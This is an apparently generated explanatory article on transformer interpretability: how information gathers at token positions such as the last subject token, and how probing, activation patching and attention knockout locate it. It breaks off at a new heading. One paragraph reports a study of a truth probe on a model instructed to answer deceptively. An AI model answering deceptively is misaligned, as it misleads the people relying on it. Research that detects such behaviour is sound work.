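# How token position shapes where information is aggregated inside transformers

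## How information moves between token positions and how it is located

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors change from layer to layer, and each comes to hold information about more than its original token. For example, the vector for the last word of a name may hold facts about the person or place, and the vector at the end of a request may hold what the whole request is about. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, often find such information concentrated at a few token positions.

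The positions matter for editing facts in a model, steering its behaviour and monitoring it, because each involves choosing where in the text to intervene or measure. Most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download, with up to a few tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Few people have been able to check how far these findings apply to the leading commercial models.

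### The grid of hidden states

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, picture the computation as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell is a hidden state: the vector the model holds for one position after one layer. The step from one layer to the next is

h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

where i is the position and l the layer. The term a_i(l) is the output of attention, and m_i(l) is the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The grid starts from h_i(0), a vector that stands for the token itself plus, in GPT-2, one that stands for its place in the sequence. Since each layer adds to the previous vector and never replaces it, the states at one position form a running sum, the residual stream. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so a six-token prompt fills 288 cells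 above the starting row.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another, because the MLP takes only the vector at its own position. For position i, attention computes a weight for every position available to it. The weights add up to one, and the output is a weighted sum of transformed versions of the vectors at those positions. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own weights. If an answer depends on a word ten tokens back, at least one head must have moved information forward from that word's position. The tracing method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) relies on attention being the only route between positions.

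This is true of standard transformers but not of every language model. Mamba models pass a recurrent state along the sequence instead of using attention, and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the tracing method to them.

### What each position can draw on

GPT-style models also have a causal mask, which lets each position draw information only from itself and earlier positions. The model sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, so the softmax, which turns scores into weights, gives those positions a weight of zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it.

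Meng and colleagues use the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". If each word is one token, the six positions are as follows.

| Position | Can draw on | Cannot yet reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The | "The" | anything else in the prompt |
| Space | "The Space" | that the name ends in "Needle" |
| Needle | "The Space Needle" | that the prompt is about location |
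| is | "The Space Needle is" | what sort of statement follows |
| in | "The Space Needle is in" | that the next word is "downtown" |
| downtown | the whole prompt | only the tokens still to come |

"Needle" is the last subject token, the final token of the name a factual prompt is about, and the earliest position at which the full name is available. Its hidden states are exactly the same whether the prompt goes on "is in downtown" or "was designed by". So if a fact about Seattle sits there, the model put it there before the question arrived. (Real tokenisers are less tidy. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, splitting "Needle" into "Need" and "le", which makes "le" the last subject token.)

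Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that attention never brings new information to the first token, because it has no earlier token to attend to, while every later position can attend to it. The last token can attend to the whole prompt, and the model computes the next token only from the top-layer hidden state at the last position.

That leaves many possible routes. Information about the name can go straight from "Needle" to "downtown", or stop at "is" in one layer and move on in a later one. Whatever route it takes, it has to fit into a single final vector of fixed size, along with everything else the prediction needs. Lee calls this over-squashing and cites Barbero and colleagues, who showed that when two long sequences differ only in their final token, the vectors at that token can become almost indistinguishable as the sequences grow.

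### Why early and late tokens start with an advantage

The mask also gives some positions more influence on the output than others, whatever the words are. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the mask as a graph whose arrows show which tokens can feed into which. They prove that in a stack of attention layers with no residual stream, the content of every position converges on the first token as depth grows. The first token has a path to every other position, and softmax never gives a permitted position zero weight, so the first token's share of each position's content keeps growing.

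Trained models do not collapse in this way, and Wu and colleagues left the mismatch as an open problem. The residual stream explains it, and a toy calculation shows its effect. Take three tokens and two layers, and let each position spread its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the last position is a third of each token. The second layer averages the outputs of the first, so the first token's share of the last position rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.61. If each layer instead keeps half of the old vector and takes only the other half from attention, the first token's share after two layers is 0.32.

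| Share in the last position after two layers | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Half attention, half old vector | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

With the old vector carried along, the middle token comes out lowest and the profile has the shape of a U.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, work this out for realistic networks. They describe layer t by the matrix R(t) = (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t A(t), where A(t) describes how attention moves information between positions, I is the identity matrix (every position keeps what it has) and λ_t is the share that comes from attention in that layer. The last row of the product of all the layers' matrices gives each token's influence on the final position. For a finite number of layers, and assuming that later positions put their weight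 further along the sequence than earlier ones do, they prove that causal masking shifts influence towards early tokens, while a stronger residual path shifts it towards late ones. Position encodings that favour recent tokens strengthen the shift towards late tokens. The combined influence is often U-shaped across positions, though the theory does not require this.

They derive λ from measurements on each trained model, and it varies by layer. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, with models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, they compared the predicted profile with a gradient measure of how much each input token affects the output. They measured the gap between the two profiles as the average distance influence would have to shift to make them match, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The gap was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for theirs. A fixed half-and-half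 mix, as in the toy case, was barely better than attention alone (0.60), because over dozens of layers its predicted influence also concentrates on the first token. In the limit of infinite depth, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of the λ values is finite. Otherwise, all the influence goes to the first token.

Even an untrained transformer can give tokens at the start and end of a text more influence than those in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) starts from random weights, which on average spread attention evenly. With attention alone, a token a fraction x of the way through the text has influence (ln 1/x)^(H−1)/(H−1)! after H layers. This is the same at every position for one layer, but for two or more it grows without limit towards the start. The residual path adds a spike at the last token. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the measured profile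 matched the formula with a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing the rotary position encoding made almost no difference. The U-shaped profile remained after training, with sharp local spikes on top. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents with no separator, the trained model's spikes fell at the joins.

Both theories describe influence, which does not guarantee successful retrieval. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave for later work the link to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poor use of material in the centre of a long text. Chowdhury does not claim that the bias is insurmountable. Still, the theories provide a baseline. The architecture alone gives the first and last tokens roughly this large an influence, so finding it is weak evidence that a model has learned to gather information there. Concentration at "Needle", or at a comma in mid-text,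 is harder to attribute to the architecture.

### Probing, patching and knockout

Researchers have three main ways to find out where a piece of information is and whether it does anything.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the hidden states at a chosen position and layer. High accuracy means the property is decodable there, but a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to run control tasks that attach random labels to words. A probe that also does well on those tasks has learned the words rather than the property.

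A good probe can also rely largely on features the model barely uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the hidden state at the final prompt token into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Deleting features that the probe weighted heavily and that the model's answer was also sensitive to flipped 13 to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Over five resamples, the gap narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%, but the order was the same every time. The evidence comes from one model and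 one task.

Activation patching tests where information is located by intervening on hidden states instead of only observing them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a second prompt that differs in some key respect, overwrites one hidden state with the saved one, and checks how the output changes. Copying a state from the clean prompt into the corrupted one (denoising) tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to single out the last subject token, is a kind of denoising that adds random noise to the subject's token embeddings instead of using a second prompt.

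Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. With "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", it identifies states that deal with the landmark. If the second prompt is instead an Italian translation of the first, it identifies states that deal with the language. A restored state also includes everything that earlier layers moved into it. Restoring the last position at the top layer always recovers the answer, by construction, so restoration is informative mainly at other positions or in lower layers. Hase and colleagues also found that a strong restoration effect does not indicate which layer to edit.

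Attention knockout blocks attention between positions instead of swapping states. Geva and colleagues set the attention scores from one position to another to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, and measure the drop in the probability of the correct answer. They block several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies the same method to models that control robots, explains that information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual connections. A large drop means that important information travels directly between those positions at those layers, but, as Geva and colleagues note, it does not show where that information is located. A small drop is less informative, because the information may have moved to a neighbouring token before the blocked layers.

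### Three tests of a bottleneck

A position is a bottleneck for a piece of information if it holds the information, the output depends on it, and little of the information bypasses it. No single method covers all of that, so it makes sense to test each candidate position in three ways. It passes the decoding test if a probe or similar method can read the information from its hidden state. It passes the restoration test if putting its clean state back into a corrupted run recovers the output. It passes the removal test if removing that state from an otherwise clean run is enough to lose the output.

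An invented example shows how probing, restoring and overwriting the same position can give different pictures of its role. Suppose a model completes "Mara lives in Oslo, so her home city is" with "Oslo" at a probability of 0.90. A probe at the comma recovers the city almost perfectly. Replacing the word "Oslo" with noise lowers the probability to 0.05, and restoring the comma's clean state raises it to 0.80. These results show that the comma holds the city and can supply it, but not that it is the only route. Overwriting the comma in the clean run with its noised state, at every layer, lowers the probability only to 0.88, because the final position can also take the city directly from the word "Oslo". When attention from all later positions to "Oslo" is cut as well, the probability drops to 0.07. Someone who monitored or edited only the comma would therefore miss the second route.

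Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR gate and warn that real models contain them. Some attention heads take over when a researcher disables another head, and in one study they cite, this backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Removing a component then makes it look less important than it normally is. When the output instead needs two positions at once, removing either one destroys the output, but restoring either one alone does not recover it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats patching as strongest when combined with ablation (deleting a component outright), fresh prompts and control interventions on unrelated states.

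An experiment meant to remove information may not actually remove it. A common shortcut is to delete only the direction in the hidden state that a probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after each such deletion, in small models on tasks such as counting open brackets, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case tried. Suppose a state stores the same bit y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, a new one works perfectly, and the model may or may not suffer depending on which copy its later layers use. On the bracket task, the model lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, even though the bracket depth was still fully readable.

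Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance. In two small pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of the original task accuracy, while random deletions of the same size removed less than 3%. Most of the task accuracy therefore depended on representations that had seemed unused. Deletion did the most damage at a different layer from the one where a probe read the variable best.

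For a claim about a whole position, overwriting the entire vector avoids the problem of the second copy but also destroys whatever else was stored there. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to overwrite with a state from a closely matched prompt rather than with zeros. This keeps unrelated content in place and tends to leave the model in a more normal condition.

### Position by index and position by role

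"The third token" and "the last token of the name" refer to the same position in the Space Needle prompt, but to different positions in most others. Patching by index works only when both prompts have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration (2026)*, a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, therefore excludes every kind of damage that changes the token count from its patching experiments.

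Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, get round this with schemas, which label stretches of a prompt by their role. In a set of prompts about how long events lasted, "war" in one and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, although one is longer. Role is more useful than exact position for most purposes, and it can stay the same when the wording changes. The paper also measures the effect of ignoring position and adding up a connection's importance over the whole prompt. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, its total can be close to zero. In GPT-2 small, on a task about which of two people receives an object, allowing such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with a 3.9% difference between subsets of the data.

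Chat software wraps each user message in a template of special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn starts and stops, so these positions have roles fixed in advance. The tokens between the message and the reply, called post-instruction tokens, are the same for every request. They can attend to the whole request, and the model predicts the first token of its answer from the last of them.

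## The last token of a name and the recall of facts

When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the city has to come from what the model learned in training, because the prompt doesn't mention it. Researchers have repeatedly traced this kind of recall to the last token of the name. The standard account, based mostly on GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J, has three steps. Early layers combine the tokens of the name at its last token. MLP layers add facts about the named person or thing to the vector there. Later layers then use attention to move the requested fact to the end of the prompt. Work on other models supports much of this account but has also found other routes.

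### Combining the tokens of a name

Tokenisers split uncommon words and names into pieces that mean little by themselves. The tokeniser of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, turns "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model has to build a vector that stands for the whole word, and it can do so only at the last piece or later, because the causal mask blocks each position from using the tokens after it. Likewise, the vector at "Space" is the same whether the text goes on to name the Space Needle, *Space Jam* or a space station.

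Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for signs of this step in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of varied text to predict, from one hidden state, the token at that position or at a neighbouring one. They then tested the probes on factual prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7b. At the last token of a name, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. There was no such drop at other positions, including earlier tokens of the same name. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for instance, the probes soon fail to identify either word, although the model still answers correctly. The same drop occurred at the ends of long words and names in Wikipedia articles, so the short factual prompts are not the cause.

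This is indirect evidence that the model merges the tokens, because a linear probe fails both when information is gone and when it has changed into a form the probe cannot use. The drop is also not a reliable marker of individual names. Feucht and colleagues used it to pick out the units that a model treats as single words. Of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia, 44.9% were multi-token words or names with Llama-2-7b, against about 5% with Llama-3-8b, and the method missed most of the words and names in the text. They also point out that a model does not always need the end of a name. After "The", "E" and "iff", it may already have enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

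More direct evidence comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which searches for single MLP neurons that respond to one person or thing across many prompts. In a 28-layer model, the neuron that responded most consistently at the name was in layers 0 to 5 for 99.0% of the names. Suppressing the Obama neuron substantially reduced recall of facts about Obama, while recall of facts about Trump stayed close to normal. So the model seems to identify the person within the first few layers and to depend on that identification when it later recalls facts.

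### Adding facts about the subject

In the second step, enrichment, the vector at the last subject token comes to hold many facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues measured this by passing the vector through the model's output layer, as if predicting the next word, and listing the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the list from layer 40 of GPT-2 XL includes "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the fifty also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words.

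At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to almost 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the share at the name's first token, the token after the name or the end of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of a name's tokens, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

To find where the added material came from, they cancelled the updates to this position from ten consecutive layers at a time. Cancelling the early MLP updates cut the share at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. The early MLPs therefore add most of this material.

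This measure gives only a rough picture of vectors in lower layers, because the output layer is designed for the top of the network. It also counts any token related to the subject, even if it is wrong as a fact. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment seems to make a broad set of associations available, not all of them correct, and the model still has to select from them.

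### Carrying the answer to the end of the prompt

Selection depends on the relation, the part of the prompt that specifies which fact is wanted, such as "is in downtown". Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to see when the relation and the information about the subject reach the final position. Blocking the final position's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens lowered that probability by 35 to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the information about the subject, regardless of their order in the prompt.

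Attention often carries the answer itself from the name to the final position. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2 XL, the attention update to the final position in at least one layer had the model's answer as its top token when put through the output layer. Geva and colleagues call this an extraction event. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name, so attention does more than copy the strongest association. Some of the selection appears to be built into the attention heads. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights already linked the subject to the answer.

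They repeated the count while limiting what the final position could attend to, which is close to testing what happens when the last subject token is removed.

| What the final position could attend to | Queries with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Everything except the last subject token | 37.7% |
| Everything except the whole name | 30.2% |
| Only the name and itself | 42.1% |
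| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% |

The rest of the name adds nothing to extraction when the last subject token is available. If that token is blocked, extraction falls by almost half, but more than a third of queries still have an extraction event. Some information about the subject probably reaches the end of the prompt through the words in between, which can also attend to the name. So in GPT-2 XL, most of the information about the subject passes through its last token, but extraction does not strictly depend on that token.

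Extraction also seems to need preparation. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studies a simpler task, in which the model copies a name from the prompt instead of recalling a fact. Attention in the second half of the layers copies the name. It succeeds more often if the early layers have attended to the same position, even when the experimenters give those layers a different name at that position. Early attention must therefore supply something other than the name, perhaps a record of where to look.

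### The causal-tracing experiment

Meng and colleagues had identified the same token position a year before Geva and colleagues. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's tokens and then restores one clean hidden state at a time. They ran it on 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, testing every position and layer with ten samples of noise per statement. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings.

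The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. The difference, 18.6 percentage points by their calculation, is the total effect. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the part of the lost probability that comes back when that state alone is restored:

indirect effect = P(answer, noise with one state restored) − P(answer, noise)

A strong effect was expected at the end of the prompt. Elsewhere, the largest average effect was 8.7 points, at layer 15 of the last subject token. Meng and colleagues also restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs at this position. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten at a time. Restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, which fits the idea that the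 model retrieves the fact at the name and then moves it to the end. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar maps, though attention played a larger role in the first layers at the name.

The 8.7-point effect is just under half of the 18.6-point loss, and the experiment does not show what accounts for the rest. Part of the gap comes from averaging, since the best layer varies from fact to fact. Picking the best layer at the last subject token separately for each statement gives an average gain of 11 points, or about 60% of the loss, though this figure is slightly inflated because the highest of many noisy results is partly luck. The other tokens of the name also stay noisy after a restoration, and later positions can still draw on them. For some names, an earlier token is decisive.

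The comparison between MLPs and attention is also less clear than it looks. The 6.6 and 1.6 points come from ten-layer windows and the 8.7 from a single state, so they are not shares of the same total. An MLP's output also depends on what attention has already gathered from the rest of the name, so the effect of restoring that output includes some of attention's contribution.

Restoring a state also doesn't show what the state contains. It might hold facts about the subject, or it might only identify the subject so that later layers can look up the facts. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention in the same way did not have a comparable effect. So the middle MLPs add something at this position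 that the model needs to produce the answer, and once they have added it, the state no longer depends on them. Geva and colleagues' lists of related words suggest that they add information related to the subject.

Finally, restoring states cannot show what the relation contributes, because the experiment leaves the relation intact throughout. Almost a third of the original probability survives the noise, and some of that may come from the relation alone, since "is in downtown" makes any large city a reasonable guess.

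### What the relation contributes

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reversed the experiment by adding the noise to the relation. In GPT-2 XL, restoring components at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points on average across layers, while no other position recovered more than 0.06. The pattern was similar in GPT-J (3.15 against 0.06). In Llama-2-7b, the effect was tiny everywhere, at 0.06 for the last relation token and 0.02 or less elsewhere.

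In these prompts, however, the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. A large effect is expected there, so the comparison cannot separate the token's role in the relation from its role in prediction. Liu and colleagues found more informative evidence by passing the vector at this position through the output layer. The number of words that fit the relation grew up to about layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Cancelling the MLP updates there reduced that number much more than cancelling attention did. The final position therefore has its own enrichment process, which builds up candidate answers to the type of question.

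In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) show how the two sets of candidates combine, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. They split each attention head's contribution to the answer according to the tokens it came from. Some heads draw almost entirely on the subject and promote facts about it whatever the question, so they still promote "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Other heads draw on the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of capital cities, largely regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and the MLPs at the final position also promote answers of the right type.

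Attention heads can produce the right answer together even when no group of them does so alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heads drawing on "Colosseum" add 2 to the scores of "Rome" and "Italy", and the heads drawing on "is in the country of" add 2 to "Italy" and "Spain". Each group alone leaves "Italy" tied with a wrong answer. Together they give "Italy" a score of 4 and the other two a score of 2 each, which softmax turns into a probability of 79% for "Italy" among the three. On this view, the last subject token provides one of several contributions to the answer, which helps to explain why restoring it recovers only part of the answer.

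There is also some evidence that a relation token other than the last one plays a role in recall. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 100 prompts whose subject was a single token. In all four models they tried, the token right after the subject had a larger effect than it did with longer names. They suggest that a one-token name gives the model too few positions to build up facts, so it does some of this at the next token. The experiment did not test that explanation.

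### A second route through the final position

A patched state includes the results of earlier layers, so patching cannot easily show whether a position looks up a fact or only passes it on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by swapping weights instead of states. They fine-tune a model on new facts and keep the original. They then combine the two into a single model, choosing for each token whether to use the original or the fine-tuned weights. If the model needs the fine-tuned weights at a position to answer correctly, the lookup depends on computation there.

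They used four models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8b and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. For the new facts, they invented 1,000 sets of film details, such as which actors starred together in a made-up film, and wrote these up in about 10,000 short training texts. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's top five predictions.

Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the final position recovered nearly all the accuracy of the fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none. For some models and sentences, one of the two places alone was enough. The model could add the new fact to its representation of the name while processing the name, or recall the fact only at the final position.

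Recall at the final position was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Only GPT-2 XL kept much of its accuracy when every position except the last had the new weights. So GPT-2 XL, which provided most of the early evidence, also depends most on enrichment at the name, and the standard account may fit it better than it fits newer models.

The same experiments help address the confound in Liu and colleagues' prompts. Nief and colleagues wrote questions whose final token was neither part of the relation nor a preposition belonging to it. Recall still happened at the final position, which suggests that being last in the prompt matters more than which word is there.

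Their study covers facts learned in fine-tuning, mostly from templated text. A smaller test, in which Gemma learned from twenty Wikipedia articles on recent films, gave the same overall pattern, but each route was weaker on its own. The new weights also covered every token of the actor's name, so the results support recall at the name, but not specifically at its last token.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds a similar pair of routes for facts that change over time. "In 2010, Lionel Messi played for" has a different answer from the same prompt with 2022. In four open models, the year affects the answer partly through the last subject token, whose vector changes with the year. The final position also attends to the year directly, and MLPs there use it to favor the right answer. The effects of the two routes add together, and most queries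 use both. With a causal mask, the first route works only if the year comes before the name.

### Attention and MLPs in different model families

Choe and colleagues traced 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families to test whether the findings from GPT models hold for other families. In all four families the early effects appeared at the last subject token, but the component responsible varied. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the early MLP outputs had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had a large effect, and in the smaller ones it was dominant.

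A second test seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues restored the hidden state but put back the noisy output of one component, in the layer where its effects were most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this removed 83.55% of the effect when the component was the MLP, but only 8.25% when it was attention. By this test, Qwen depends on MLPs even more than GPT-2 XL, where the MLP figure was 69.52%. Choe and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the test, because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. They therefore cancelled five consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top fifty tokens were close in meaning to known facts about the subject. In Qwen, cancelling early attention substantially reduced this count.

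That result has another possible explanation. If early attention combines the pieces of a name, cancelling it leaves the MLPs without a complete name to look up, so the number of related words would fall even if the facts were all in the MLPs. The prompts with one-token subjects are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because early attention remained strong in Qwen even with no pieces to combine. The noise in those prompts affected only the subject token, so the restored attention output could not have brought in a missing part of the name from elsewhere.

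Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that MLPs at the last subject token contributed most in this model too, followed by early attention. The claim that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL is therefore fairly well supported, but whether early attention outweighs the MLPs depends on the test and perhaps on model size. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, and none of these explained the difference between families. Families also have exceptions, such as LLaMA-3.2-3B, where cancelling early attention did more damage than in the other LLaMA models.

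### Names that arrive as images

When a vision-language model receives a photograph of a glacier and a question about "the entity shown", the text contains no name and therefore no last subject token. Many of these models attach an image encoder to an existing language model, the backbone, so researchers can compare recall of the same facts when the subject is a picture and when it is a name.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, made this comparison for 14 models, using 1,000 questions for each and leaving out any image the model failed to identify. Eleven of the 14 did worse with images, including GPT-4o, which fell from 77% to 73%. The largest drops were in the LLaVA family, which adds an image encoder to a finished language model with relatively little further training.

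To see why, they estimated how much each layer's MLP and attention outputs mattered to the answer. With a name in text, the LLaVA models' backbones had the two familiar sites, in the early layers at the name and in later layers at the end of the prompt. With an image, only the late site remained. Both sites remained in Gemma-3-12B, which was trained on images and text together from the start, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has an added encoder but was trained very heavily on images.

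Venhoff and colleagues argue that the LLaVA models recognise the subject too late, after the early MLPs that would normally add facts about it. Probes for identifying the pictured object did poorly in these models' early layers and improved sharply only in the middle to late layers. In Gemma and Qwen, the probes did well from the first layers onwards.

They tested this by copying early MLP outputs from the backbone, which had processed the name as text, into the LLaVA models. On questions that the backbone had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not, this corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when the same outputs were copied to random positions. The missing early step therefore accounts for part of the problem. The 35% may understate the step's importance, because there was no natural position to copy into and fine-tuning had changed the backbone inside each LLaVA model.

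If the problem is that the name never appears as text, having the model describe the image in words before answering should help. It did for most models, as these accuracy figures show.

| Model | Name in text | Image | Name in text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
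| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Reasoning helped more with images than with text in all four, and it closed the gap for Pixtral-12B. However, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point with reasoning. Gemma-3-12B also gained more with images even though it started with no gap, so reasoning must do more than supply a missing name.

### Models that attend in both directions

The causal mask is an obvious explanation for the role of the last subject token, and masked diffusion models can be used to test it. These models learn to fill in random tokens of a text that have been replaced with a mask symbol. They generate text by starting from a row of mask symbols and replacing them over several steps. They have no causal mask, so "Space" can draw on "Needle" as easily as "Needle" can draw on "Space". If the causal mask were the whole explanation, the last token of a name should lose its special role in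 these models.

Park and Jo traced two diffusion language models, each alongside an ordinary left-to-right model of similar size. They paired LLaDA-8B, which its developers trained from scratch, with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. They added eight mask symbols to each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. In all four models, the effect of restoration peaked in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. In the two diffusion models, setting the MLP outputs at that token to zero, ten layers at a time, did the most damage in roughly the same layers, so the removal and restoration results agree.

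However, the peaks were much lower in the diffusion models. Park and Jo expressed each effect as a percentage of the probability that the noise had removed. They also sorted the facts by the model's initial confidence in the answer, because restoration tends to work better for confident answers.

| Model | Attention | Peak, least confident third of facts | Peak, most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
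| LLaMA-3-8B | backwards only | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | both directions | 17.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | backwards only | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B | both directions | 33.6% | 52.6% |

Matching the facts by confidence did not remove the difference. LLaDA's peak was between 18% and 57% of LLaMA's, and Dream's was between 41% and 72% of Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

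Dream is the weaker test because its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, so it may have inherited its use of the last token from a model with a causal mask. That would also fit with its peaks being higher than LLaDA's. LLaDA did not start from such a model, so its peak shows that a model can come to favour the last token of a name without a causal mask. This may be because the end of a name is often its most informative part, as with surnames. Tracing LLaDA on names whose most distinctive word comes first would test that. A causal mask probably makes the concentration much stronger, but comparing diffusion models with causally masked ones cannot prove it, since their training tasks also differ.

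*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also traces a diffusion model and finds the effect almost entirely on the subject's tokens, with one peak in layers 0 to 8 and another in layers 18 to 25. The later peak passes on what the earlier one retrieved. Within the early block, restoring the attention output of layer 0 alone gave an effect of 0.238, restoring the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. No single MLP layer exceeded about 0.03, so testing one layer at a time would have suggested that only attention mattered, even though the MLPs have a much larger effect when restored together. A similar arrangement in Qwen's early layers could explain why different tests of that model disagree.

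## Punctuation and label words as summaries of earlier text

A full stop can gather information about a sentence, much as the last token of a name gathers information about the name. In "The spy helped the poet.", every word is available to the model at "poet", but only the full stop marks the end of the sentence. If attention heads copy information from the words to the full stop in one layer, heads in later layers can read it there instead of going back to each word. The full stop can then carry the content of a whole clause, even though it has almost no meaning of its own. Label words can do the same for an example in a prompt, as when "Positive" follows a sample review.

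### What punctuation marks hold

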